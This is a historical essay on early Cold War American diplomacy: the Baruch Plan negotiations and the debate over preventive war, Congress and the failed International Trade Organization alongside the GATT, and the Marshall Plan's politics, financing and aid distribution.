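Five days later, Gromyko proposed to reverse the order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, gives the terms of his draft convention. Governments would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks (which only the United States had) within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations, and the veto would remain.

According to another newspaper report, *Soviet’s Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, starting with the ban on poisoning wells. At the end of July Gromyko conceded that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had no bombs after three months and no reliable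 way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Moscow shifted its position somewhat in the autumn. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov in October that their position looked weak because the Soviets seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

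At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for another report, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a plan.

### The bargain from Moscow's side

The table follows the order that Barnard and colleagues expected, with Baruch's condition that the bombs come last.

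| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and ratification | Nothing yet | Some theoretical knowledge |
| Control of raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium, and control over its mines | The same, and most of its remaining scientific secrets |
| Control of production | Any plants it had built, and the right to build more | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the skills needed to run them |
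| Final stage | Its chance of having a bomb | Its bombs, and the knowledge of how to build them |

Moscow would have gained something from the first disclosures, which Acheson's committee estimated might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. But the second stage was far riskier for the Soviet Union than for the United States, which would still have its bombs. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. A survey of Soviet mines would also have helped American military planners, who had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union.

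Moscow also had reason to doubt that the final stage would ever come. A treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

Stalin could reject the plan and build his own bomb, and his decision depended partly on how soon he expected to have it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Moscow valued a world without atomic bombs at 80, a world in which both sides had them at 60, and a plan abandoned halfway, after the Americans had mapped Soviet mines, at 10. If Moscow expected its own bomb soon, refusal was worth almost 60, and it would accept only if it saw at least a 71 per cent chance that Washington would complete the plan. If its own bomb was decades away, refusal might be worth only 30, and a 29 per cent chance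 would be enough.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the American project with the British team, passed information to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the bomb was made. In 1946 Soviet scientists still struggled to separate uranium and build an experimental reactor. They first started the reactor on 25 December, just before the Commission's vote, and tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

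Most American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, had warned that others could catch up within four years. But Barnard and colleagues allowed for five to twenty years, and an American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet uranium ore was too poor to use without a revolution in extraction methods. In 1948 he likened Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car. Washington's terms might therefore have tempted a country with no early prospect of a bomb, but the Soviet Union was three years away from one.

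### Preventive war and the ultimatum

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe name Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A man who heard one of his speeches remembered him going further and arguing that the United States should attack first, because the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and history showed that the two powers would eventually fight a war far worse than either world war. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged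 that he had, and said that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The argument for preventive war can hold even if a later war is not certain. If the later war would kill ten times as many people as a war fought at once, a one in ten chance of it makes the expected deaths equal. But a war in the 1940s would also have to prevent the later one for good. Bombing could have delayed the Soviet atomic programme, but to stop it permanently the United States would have had to occupy the Soviet Union or keep attacking it.

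It had no means of doing either. The United States had a few dozen bombs at most in 1947, and planners did not know where many of the Soviet atomic plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. They roughly estimate that millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people in allied countries would have died. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and some officials thought a surprise attack would violate the country's principles.

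Officials who expected the atomic monopoly to last for years saw no urgent reason to start a war to preserve it, just as they saw little reason to give Moscow better terms. Members of Congress began to discuss preventive war more openly in 1950, after the Soviet test had made such a war more dangerous.

### Whether better terms could have worked

Washington could have made a more generous offer by dropping its demand on the veto, setting a date for ending bomb production, and putting its plants under international supervision while the Authority was surveying Soviet mines. This would have made the American promise more believable and a breakdown less damaging to Moscow. In the example, if an abandoned plan were worth 40 to Moscow instead of 10, Moscow would accept at a 50 per cent chance of completion.

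No such offer would have worked if Stalin preferred a world with two atomic arsenals to one with none. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and they conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Inspection was the obstacle that better diplomacy could have done least to remove. Any system open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his rule. A compromise between the two plans, with a ban and fairly light inspection, would not have solved this, because light inspection would have failed for the reasons the American consultants had already given.

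The evidence about Stalin is thinner than these judgements suggest. Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs, so the refusal may have depended partly on what Stalin expected from Washington. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had and, like Moscow, were negotiating for propaganda. No one made Stalin a better offer, though he would probably have refused that too.

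The wide gap in power between the United States and the Soviet Union was an obstacle to agreement, although in Ikenberry's theory such a gap helps the leading state to strike a bargain, at least with other democracies. The United States would have had to give up bombs it already had in return for a Soviet promise not to build any, and no timetable could make both sides equally safe at every stage. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier to reach if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces. Washington and Moscow first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when neither had a clear lead.

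## Congress and the International Trade Organization, 1945–50

The International Trade Organization (ITO) failed after governments had agreed on it, unlike the Baruch Plan, which never reached the Senate because Washington and Moscow could not agree. More than fifty governments agreed on the ITO's charter at Havana in March 1948 and then waited for Congress, which never voted on it. In the meantime, a narrower agreement, the GATT, took effect without a congressional vote and governed most trade among non-communist countries until 1995.

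### What Truman could offer

The US Constitution gives Congress control of tariffs. In the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, Congress gave the president power for three years to cut any duty by up to half if another country made concessions in return. Congress renewed the act several times, and by 1945 American negotiators had used up much of this authority.

The July 1945 renewal of the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act ran for three years and let Truman cut duties by up to half from their level at the start of that year. A duty of 60 per cent in 1934 might already have fallen to 30, and could now fall to 15. Time described a House debate on party lines, in which Republicans predicted unemployment and Speaker Rayburn read out a letter from Truman calling the bill vital to his administration. The House passed the bill by 239 to 153.

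The American negotiators' authority had important limits. They had to bargain product by product and could not offer to abolish a duty. Nor could they change how customs officers valued imports or the law that required extra duties on subsidised goods. In February 1947, after talks with the Republican senators Vandenberg and Eugene Millikin, Truman also ordered that every new agreement include an escape clause allowing the United States to withdraw a concession that seriously injured an American industry.

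Within those limits, though, foreign governments could rely on the State Department's promises. In *The International Trade Organization*, Toye quotes the political scientist Stephan Haggard, who argues that the 1934 act made American commitments credible and so let Washington use the size of its market as a bargaining tool.

### The tariff bargain at Geneva

The administration therefore planned to use the 1945 authority to cut tariffs at once, and to put the wider rules of trade into a charter that Congress could approve later. In 1947 delegates from 23 countries met in Geneva to do both. Each pair of countries bargained over the goods they traded most with each other, then extended the results to all the other countries. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947) reports 106 of these negotiations, among countries that had accounted for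 70 per cent of world trade in 1938.

Congress nearly wrecked the talks in June by passing a bill that allowed new fees on imported wool. Australia, which had little else to sell to Americans, threatened to leave. Truman vetoed the bill and offered to cut the wool duty by a quarter.

The final American offers were modest given the number of negotiations. Based on 1939 figures, the United States promised to lower duties on 23 per cent of its imports. On another 57 per cent, most of which already entered duty-free, it promised only to keep the existing treatment. It offered nothing on the remaining 20 per cent. In return, other countries lowered duties or preferences on $390 million of American exports and promised not to raise them on $664 million more. These totals exclude the Low Countries, India and Pakistan.

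The chief American target was still imperial preference. Britain and the dominions agreed not to widen their preferences, which no earlier negotiation had achieved, but Britain would not abolish them. It argued that the American tariff cuts were too small to justify abolition, and under the 1945 act the Americans could not offer to halve a duty twice. According to Toye, the Americans threatened to withhold Marshall aid, and the British called their bluff. The Americans could hardly carry out the threat while they were trying to rescue Britain.

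### From the American draft to the Havana Charter

The State Department published its draft of the charter in September 1946. Over the next eighteen months, conferences in London, Geneva and Havana rewrote much of it.

| Subject | What Washington wanted | What the Havana Charter provided |
|---|---|---|
| Import quotas to protect new industries | A ban, unless the ITO agreed beforehand | Automatic approval in several cases, such as industries started between 1939 and 1948 |
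| Preferences between neighbouring countries | None short of a full customs union | Free trade areas, and some preferences for the sake of development |
| Foreign investment | Firm protection against seizure | Seizure only on "just", "reasonable" or "appropriate" terms |
| Votes in the ITO | More votes for larger economies | One vote for each member |

Australia had pressed since the war for a commitment to full employment. It feared that a slump in the United States would cut American imports and leave other countries short of dollars. The charter gained a chapter on employment, but it only committed each member to pursue full employment by methods that suited its own institutions. The proposal for governments to coordinate their policies was dropped.

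Development caused far more trouble. At the London conference in 1946, India, China, Lebanon, Brazil and Chile asked for the right to use import quotas to protect industries they were building up. The American delegation responded by drafting a chapter on development, under which the ITO would judge each request. Washington expected to have a large say in those decisions. At Havana most of the 56 delegations came from poorer countries, and they rejected the requirement for prior approval. They pointed out that the charter already excused richer countries that ran short of foreign currency. A delegate from El Salvador asked for "unequal treatment for unequally developed countries".

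The Americans eventually offered these countries an all-or-nothing package of concessions on quotas and regional preferences. Britain protested because the quotas would hurt its exports and it wanted more freedom to discriminate for its own purposes. But Clair Wilcox, the deputy head of the American delegation, had the support of fifty countries and compared Britain to "a small boy standing in front of a steam roller".

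Knorr (1948), in *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition*, thought such concessions necessary for wide membership even though the United States was in a strong bargaining position. That position was weaker in Havana than it looked, because a poor country that refused the charter could go on using quotas, and signing was not a condition of any loan. American officials also feared a public quarrel with Latin America, and a propaganda victory for Moscow if the conference collapsed.

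The investment chapter turned out worst for Washington. American companies had asked for it to protect their investments abroad, but the wording that other governments would accept could be read as giving those companies less protection than they already had. The United States would also have had one vote among more than fifty in the ITO, less than 2 per cent of the total, compared with 28 per cent in the IMF.

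### The secret treaty with Canada

One of the loopholes in the charter was an American idea. The Geneva draft allowed two countries to abolish tariffs on each other's goods only if they formed a customs union, with a common tariff on goods from everywhere else. The Havana Charter also allowed free trade areas, whose members keep their own tariffs on outside goods. Scholars had usually explained this addition as a concession to poorer countries or as a way to encourage European integration. Chase (2006), in *Multilateralism compromised*, found a different explanation in the State Department's files.

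Canada began 1947 with $1.24 billion in gold and dollars and was losing about $100 million a month, because it sold to Britain on credit and paid for American goods in cash. On 29 October its officials asked Washington for a new tariff agreement. The State Department eventually proposed a customs union. The Canadians refused, because they would have had to adopt the American tariff against the rest of the Commonwealth. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, then suggested free trade between the two countries, with each setting its own tariffs on goods from elsewhere.

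The Geneva draft did not permit a free trade area with Canada, and the American delegation in Havana was opposing other countries' trade preferences. On 7 January 1948 a colleague of Nitze's cabled that a suitable amendment might be "planted with delegation from third country". The next day Lebanon and Syria proposed an exemption, and the Americans worked through the French delegation to turn it into the text they needed. It required members of a free trade area to remove barriers on "substantially all" their trade, rather than all of it, because Washington meant to keep its quotas on Canadian wheat. Only eight American officials helped make the policy.

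The negotiators had drafted a treaty by 10 March. One of their estimates gave it 53 supporters in the Senate, 30 opponents and 13 senators whose views were unknown, so they would have needed 11 of those 13 to reach two thirds. The Senate never voted on it, because the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, feared the political risk, and his ambassador called off the signing on 1 April.

The cables are strong evidence of why American officials wanted the clause, but weaker evidence that it depended on Canada, since France, Lebanon and Syria wanted something similar for their own reasons. The clause outlasted both the treaty and the charter because the parties to the GATT copied it into their agreement as Article XXIV. By January 2005, governments had notified 154 free trade areas under that article.

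### Protectionists and perfectionists

The economist William Diebold gave the standard account of the charter's failure in *The End of the ITO* (1952). He blamed an alliance between people who wanted less free trade than the charter offered and people who wanted more. Toye thinks this explanation still holds, with some refinements.

The protectionists disliked tariff cuts and thought an organisation with the power to settle trade disputes would be a "superstate". Millikin also doubted that other governments would ever give up their controls. William Clayton, who had led the American delegation at Havana, told a Senate hearing that quotas and currency restrictions resulted from the war and would disappear as countries recovered. Millikin replied that the world was moving towards "state socialism", so the exceptions allowing them would become permanent.

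The second group included the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council, which spoke for companies that traded abroad. Diebold called them perfectionists. They supported freer trade and even some kind of trade organisation, but believed that this one would give international approval to quotas, planning and the seizure of foreign property. The businessman Philip Cortney attacked the charter in his book *The Economic Munich*.

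The Foreign Trade Council also objected to any new preferences short of a complete customs union. The State Department had therefore helped to alienate a natural ally by allowing for a secret treaty with Canada that no longer existed, and it could not explain its reasons without revealing the treaty.

Dozens of prominent businessmen belonged to a committee that supported the charter, according to Minkova's (2025) article on the American debate, *Проблема ратификации Устава Международной торговой организации во внутриполитическом дискурсе США 1948–1950 гг*. The public was favourable but showed little interest. In polls from 1947 and 1948, 59 per cent thought an organisation to increase trade was important, but only about a third had heard of the GATT or the trade agreements programme.

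The administration could not use the best argument for the charter in public. In May 1948 Wilcox told a private meeting of advisers that the charter was "very one-sided" in America's favour. He said it restricted practices that other countries used and the United States did not, and would not stop Washington from doing anything it wanted to do. He may have been too optimistic, but if he had made the case openly to Congress, other governments would have had to explain to their own parliaments why they had signed. In 1944 the British and American treasuries had given opposite accounts of the Bretton Woods agreements and still got them approved. But the ITO's defenders faced better-organised critics, who had read the exceptions closely.

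### Which party held Congress

The dates do not fit well with the many accounts that blame a Republican Congress for the failure of the International Trade Organization. One of these, the University of Warwick's *International Trade Organization*, states that "the 1948 Republican-dominated Congress would not support the Charter".

| Years | Majority in both houses | Senate seats, Democrats to Republicans | Trade measures |
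|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Democratic | 57 to 38 | Three-year renewal of the tariff authority |
| 1947–48 | Republican | 45 to 51 | GATT takes effect; one-year renewal with new restrictions |
| 1949–50 | Democratic | 54 to 42 | Truman submits the Havana Charter; neither house votes on it |
| 1951–52 | Democratic | 49 to 47 | Two-year renewal; the restrictions return |

Republicans held both houses of Congress when the Havana conference ended. That June they renewed the tariff authority for only one year and required the Tariff Commission to work out how far each duty could fall before imports injured an American industry. Truman had good reason not to send them the charter, but holding it back delayed it by a year.

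Truman submitted the International Trade Organization's charter on 28 April 1949 to a Congress in which Democrats had a majority of 12 in the Senate and 92 in the House. His message called the charter the most comprehensive economic agreement in history and warned that the alternative was "economic conflict and shrinking international trade" (Truman Library, 1949). He asked for a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house, whereas the treaty with Canada would have needed two thirds of the Senate.

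British ministers expected Congress to approve the charter. In the Board of Trade's *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation*, a Cabinet paper of 10 May 1949, the trade minister, Harold Wilson, reported that informed opinion put the odds fairly strongly in favour of approval. Britain would join only if the United States did. Wilson suggested announcing Britain's support before Congress voted, so that Congress would bear the whole blame if the charter failed.

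More practically, Wilson also wanted the charter because its looser rules would replace the ban on discriminatory import quotas in the 1945 loan agreement. He told the Cabinet that a private understanding with Washington, which Snyder had denied in 1947, already let Britain "discriminate covertly" to secure essential supplies.

Congress never voted on the charter of the International Trade Organization. In 1949 the administration gave priority to the North Atlantic Treaty and the renewal of the tariff authority. Clayton and most of the charter's other champions had left the State Department, and Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state that January, supported it without much enthusiasm. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings in the spring of 1950 but did not send the resolution on U.S. membership to the full House. The Korean War began in June, and Congress turned to emergency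 business.

In November 1950 the midterm elections cut the Democratic majority in the Senate from twelve seats to two. Two weeks later Acheson told his colleagues that the ITO had "gotten nowhere in Congress" and proposed to drop it, according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950). John Steelman, an aide to Truman, thought that even the ordinary tariff authority would be hard to renew. The election result probably made the decision easier, but a Democratic Congress had already had the charter for nineteen months without approving it.

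The State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950) gave American embassies the text of the White House's early December announcement. Washington would concentrate on the GATT because it had the "best chance of early results". Embassies could add that other bodies had taken over some of the ITO's work and that the United States still believed in its principles. Britain gave up the charter in February 1951. Only Liberia had accepted it without conditions.

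### How the GATT survived

Congress did not have to vote on the GATT because Truman promised only what it had already authorised or existing law allowed. The 1945 act authorised the tariff cuts. The rules on quotas, internal taxes and customs procedures came mostly from the draft charter, and some conflicted with American statutes. Governments therefore agreed, in a separate protocol, to apply these rules "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any government could withdraw at sixty days' notice. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began to apply the agreement on 1 January 1948.

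American officials meant to apply the GATT provisionally only until Congress approved the ITO charter. The charter's rules would then replace the corresponding part of the GATT, and the United States could accept the rest in full without a separate vote. Because Congress never approved the charter, the provisional arrangement lasted 47 years.

The State Department avoided making the GATT look like an organisation. An early draft included an interim trade committee, and Millikin objected that this was an attempt to set up the ITO without asking Congress. The negotiators removed the committee and left decisions to the member governments meeting together, which the agreement calls the "contracting parties". Willoughby (1949) explains in *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation* that Washington also insisted that the contracting parties have no staff of their own.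 They borrowed staff from the commission preparing for the ITO, and complaints had to wait for the next session.

The arrangement still worked. In 1949 Cuba claimed that the United States needed its consent to reduce tariff preferences for Cuban goods. The contracting parties rejected the claim by 14 votes to 1, and the Cuban delegation walked out.

Congress tolerated the GATT without ever endorsing it. Section 10 of the 1951 renewal, printed in the State Department's *The Trade Agreements Extension Act of June 16, 1951*, states that the act does not indicate "the approval or disapproval by the Congress" of the agreement. The same act gave American farm import quotas precedence over any trade agreement, past or future. It also required the president to withdraw tariff concessions from communist countries, one of which, Czechoslovakia, was a founding member of the GATT. Although Democrats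 had the majority, Congress restored the Republican restrictions of 1948 that it had repealed in 1949.

### A promise that needs someone else's consent

Having to satisfy Congress had helped American negotiators in the talks on the British loan, but this helps only if negotiators know what Congress will accept. In the earlier loan example, the lender needed conditions worth more than 20 and the borrower would bear up to 30. If Congress insists on at least 25, a negotiator who knows this can hold out for 27, which both Congress and the borrower will accept. A negotiator who doesn't know may settle for 22, which Congress will reject.

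Congress did not follow the Havana talks on individual articles, and according to Chase, even senior officials in Washington paid the talks little attention because they were absorbed in the Marshall Plan. Roosevelt had avoided this problem with Congress on the United Nations Charter by including senators in the delegation. Closer consultation might still not have saved the ITO. The perfectionists' demands on quotas and investment suggest that Congress's minimum terms may have been more than the poorer countries would concede, in which case no charter could have satisfied both.

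The GATT supports Ikenberry's point about the promises of democracies, since Congress had delegated the power to cut tariffs before the talks began. The charter still needed congressional approval, and foreign governments following the debate in Washington could see that the president might not get it. Most of them delayed their own approval, so Congress's hesitation stopped an organisation that more than fifty governments had negotiated. American predominance made this worse, because a trade organisation without the largest market was of little use to anyone. The administration could let the charter wait for nineteen months because it had the GATT to fall back on, but it had no fallback for European aid, which required Congress to vote new money every year.

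## The Marshall Plan, 1947–52

On 5 June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall told a Harvard audience that the United States would help Europe recover if the Europeans first agreed on a programme. He did not name a sum or exclude any country. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave sixteen countries about $13.3 billion, more than 90 per cent of it in grants.

Marshall Plan aid differed from earlier American aid more in its terms than in its size. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Marshall Plan*, puts American aid to Europe between July 1945 and December 1947 at about $11 billion, a higher annual rate than under the plan. Two thirds of that earlier aid had to be repaid. The switch to grants fits Leffler's account, in which fear of communism led the United States to offer easier terms.

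### The Soviet walkout in Paris

Bevin and his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, invited Molotov to Paris to discuss the offer, but each told the American ambassador in private that he hoped Moscow would refuse. They thought bargaining with the Soviets would waste time Europe did not have. But the French and Italian governments had dropped their communist ministers only that spring, and could not risk shutting out the Soviet Union openly.

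*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) draws on newly opened Soviet files. Parrish's half shows that Moscow took the offer seriously at first. Evgenii Varga, an economist whom Molotov consulted, expected a slump that would leave ten million Americans unemployed. He reasoned that the United States had to sell goods abroad on credit, even to bankrupt borrowers, and would try to gain some political benefit in return. If he was right, Moscow might get credits without accepting many conditions. On 22 June Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to take part, and he went to Paris himself with more than 100 people.

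The talks failed over the form of the request. Molotov wanted each country to list its own needs, so that the ministers could add up the lists and send them to Washington. Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint committee to examine and coordinate the requests. Molotov also asked for assurances on German reparations, which the other two would not give. On 3 July he warned that their plan would split Europe into two groups of states, and walked out.

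A joint plan would have required Moscow to reveal economic information, as IMF membership would have. It might also have turned eastern Europe's trade back towards the West, after two years in which Moscow had tied the region to itself through bilateral agreements. Belgium could accept joint planning without giving up much, but for Stalin it threatened the buffer zone he had won in the war. Parrish thinks the Western governments designed the programme to keep Moscow out, though they also had other reasons for wanting a joint plan.

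The east European governments still had invitations to a second conference in Paris on 12 July. On 5 July Molotov urged the Czechoslovaks to go, denounce the plan and leave with as many other delegations as possible. The Czechoslovak government accepted the invitation on 7 July, and the Polish foreign minister told the American ambassador he was certain Poland would accept too. Their eagerness seems to have alarmed Stalin, and by 8 July Molotov was telling the Czechoslovaks to withdraw.

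A Czechoslovak delegation reached Moscow on 9 July. Klement Gottwald, the communist prime minister, apparently settled the matter with Stalin before his colleagues joined them. In the Czechoslovak minutes of the later meeting, published in English in 1991 with an introduction and analysis by Kaplan and Mastný, Stalin calls the decision "a question of friendship" and argues that going to Paris would help to isolate the Soviet Union. Prague withdrew its acceptance. Warsaw refused the same evening, and the American ambassador found the Polish foreign minister "extremely apologetic".

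The American offer had not changed in those few days, but Moscow had made it dangerous to accept. This was coercion, although Stalin does not seem to have needed to make an explicit threat.

Parrish considers Soviet policy largely defensive. He thinks Stalin had hoped for limited cooperation with the West but gave up on it when he saw how strongly American money attracted the Soviet Union's neighbours. In September 1947, Soviet officials founded the Cominform, an organisation of European communist parties, to oppose the plan and tighten control in the east. Stalin's lieutenant Andrei Zhdanov told its first meeting that the world had divided into two camps. This idea was missing from early drafts of his speech, which suggests that Moscow was improvising. But Parrish had no record of the Politburo's discussions, so his account of Stalin's motives is partly inference.

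### A joint request for $19 billion

Sixteen governments attended the July conference and set up a committee to work out what they needed. The committee first estimated their deficit with the dollar zone for 1948–51 at about $29 billion. American officials doubted that Congress would pay near that much, and feared that the committee's report would be little more than a shopping list.

The State Department therefore required the Europeans to commit to production targets, stabilise their currencies, show more determination to lower trade barriers, look for other sources of dollars and set up a permanent organisation. Their report of September 1947 accepted these conditions and asked Washington for $19 billion, with another $3 billion to come from the World Bank and other lenders.

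The United States insisted on a joint plan partly because members of Congress were tired of separate requests from governments that came back for more. A joint plan also made the recipients argue with one another over their shares, when they might otherwise have argued with Washington. American officials also hoped that governments used to planning together would go on to form a single market like that of the United States, and that France would accept German recovery more easily within a European programme.

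### How the plan got through a Republican Congress

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and 1948 was a presidential election year. Vandenberg, who now chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that Marshall would have "a helluva time". Critics called the plan "a socialist blueprint" and warned that it would take money from American teachers and disabled veterans.

The administration consulted Congress from the beginning, as Roosevelt had done over the United Nations Charter. Truman met congressional leaders on 22 June 1947, and the meeting led to three committees. The first studied what Europe needed, the second what the United States could spare, and the third how larger exports would affect American prices. Vandenberg suggested the first committee and Commerce Secretary Averell Harriman led it. The administration filled it with industrialists to answer the charge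 of socialism. By autumn more than 200 members of Congress had visited Europe. The Marshall Foundation (2026) says that Truman himself suggested naming the plan after Marshall, whom Republicans trusted more.

Private supporters formed a committee of over 300 prominent Americans, who gave speeches and lobbied Congress. In early autumn half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two thirds had heard of it and 17 per cent opposed it. That month Congress approved $522 million to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter.

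Truman asked for about $17 billion over four and a quarter years, starting with $6.8 billion for the first fifteen months. Congress authorised $5.3 billion for twelve months. The monthly rate was nearly the same, but the administration would have to ask for more money every year. Congress also set up a separate agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), partly because many Republicans distrusted the State Department. Truman appointed Paul Hoffman, a Republican who ran the car maker Studebaker, to head it. To benefit American shippers and millers, Congress required half the goods to travel in American ships and a quarter of the wheat to be sent as flour.

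In February 1948 communists seized power in Prague. Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister who had gone to Moscow the previous July, died on 10 March in a fall from a window of his ministry. Three days later the Senate passed the Marshall Plan bill by 69 votes to 17. The House followed on 31 March by 329 to 74, and Truman signed the Foreign Assistance Act on 3 April. Both margins were far wider than those for the loan to Britain. The coup certainly helped, but public opposition had already faded by December, so it may have widened the majority more than it improved the plan's chances of passing. The appropriation for 1949 took about 12 per cent of the federal budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

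### From a Texas exporter to a franc account

Suppose that in 1950 a spinning mill in northern France wanted to buy Texas cotton. The French government would include the cotton in its yearly programme. The Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), a permanent body set up at Washington's request, would compare the national programmes and recommend how to divide the aid. The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) would then judge requests for goods against a list of priorities, as *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* explains. Once the ECA approved the purchase, the mill could order the cotton through its usual merchant. An American bank would pay the exporter in dollars, and the ECA would reimburse the bank.

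The mill still had to pay for its cotton. At 350 francs to the dollar, it owed 35 million francs, and the French government deposited that amount in a special account at the Bank of France. These deposits were called counterpart funds. Washington could use 5 per cent of them, in this case 1.75 million francs, for the ECA's expenses in Europe or to buy raw materials that the United States lacked. The other 33.25 million belonged to the French government, which could spend them on projects such as a power station if the ECA approved.

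France thus got the cotton without earning dollars, and the government got francs without new taxes or borrowing. But the power station still needed French workers and cement. The mill's payment took francs out of circulation, and spending the counterpart money put them back, so the timing of that spending mattered in a country with high inflation.

By the end of 1951, governments had set aside counterpart money worth about $8.6 billion. The ECA had approved the use of $7.6 billion, including $4.8 billion for investment and $2 billion for paying off public debt. Britain used its share to reduce debt, which gave American officials little say in British economic policy. France accounted for about half the money spent on production, much of it under the modernisation plan led by Jean Monnet, and so had to seek American approval more often.

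The ECA also lent about $1.14 billion at 2.5 per cent for up to 35 years. Congress had wanted more loans and reserved $1 billion for loans and guarantees in the first year. Hoffman decided not to lend more than required because repayment would have widened the dollar gap. In 1949 Congress cut the sum reserved for new loans to $150 million.

### Who received the money

The first-year shares in the last column come from the historian Alan Milward's *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984). He calculated them after subtracting aid that a country had to pass on to others.

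| Recipient | Aid, 1948–52 (millions of dollars) | Share of aid to countries | Net aid in 1948–49 as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 25% | 2.4% |
| France | 2,714 | 21% | 6.5% |
| Italy | 1,509 | 12% | 5.3% |
| West Germany | 1,391 | 11% | 2.9% |
| Netherlands | 1,084 | 8% | 10.8% |
| Greece | 707 | 5% | – |
| Austria | 678 | 5% | 14.0% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 559 | 4% | 0.6% |
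| Seven others | 1,089 | 8% | 0.3% (Sweden) to 7.8% (Ireland) |
| Regional programmes | 407 | – | – |
| Total | 13,326 | | |

Belgium's net share was small because the Economic Cooperation Administration gave it dollars on condition that it supply its neighbours with goods on equally easy terms. Switzerland joined the planning but took no aid.

UCLA Economics' *Infrastructure, Development and the Marshall Plan* puts the whole programme at about 5 per cent of American output in 1948, or a little over 1 per cent a year when spread over four years. Aid to the Netherlands and Austria was far more than 5 per cent of their output. Critics who think the plan unnecessary say that aid never exceeded that share of the recipients' output, which may be true of the group as a whole.

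### What Britain and France refused

Each recipient signed an agreement with Washington promising to stabilise its currency, raise production and supply economic information. American officials also wanted a European customs union and an OEEC strong enough to direct national policies. In 1949 Congress made the unification of Europe an explicit aim of the programme.

Britain refused to join a customs union because much of its trade was with the Commonwealth. It insisted that the OEEC take decisions unanimously, and it blocked an American attempt to put the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak in charge with wide powers. French governments were readier to consider a customs union, but they would not accept German recovery without safeguards, or give up Monnet's investments when American officials complained of inflation. The ECA delayed the release of counterpart francs to press Paris to reduce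 its deficits. French ministers raised taxes and tightened credit but kept most of the investment programme.

Washington was tougher with weaker governments. It threatened to cut off aid to Italy for not adopting recommended programmes, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece until the government acted. A threat to stop aid to Britain or France was hard to believe, because carrying it out might have caused the collapse that the aid was meant to prevent. American officials did not always want austerity, and they complained that Italy was building up reserves instead of investing.

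Washington had more success with trade within Europe. The OEEC countries removed half of their quotas on one another's goods by the end of 1949 and three quarters by February 1951. In 1950 they also set up the European Payments Union, with $350 million from the United States. If France owed Belgium $50 million, Belgium owed Britain $50 million and Britain owed France $50 million, the union cancelled all three debts, and none of the three countries needed dollars to settle them. A country with an overall deficit could settle part of it on credit and paid the rest in gold or dollars.

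This was close to what Keynes had proposed for the whole world in 1942, but it covered only the members and their currency areas, and the United States contributed a fixed sum. It hurt American exporters, because members freed trade with one another before they freed imports from the dollar area. Washington had used the loan to Britain to attack such discrimination, but now helped pay for a system that relied on it. Cardwell's explanation of American policy is consistent with this, since trade within Europe might lead to freer trade later, but American firms bore the cost in the meantime.

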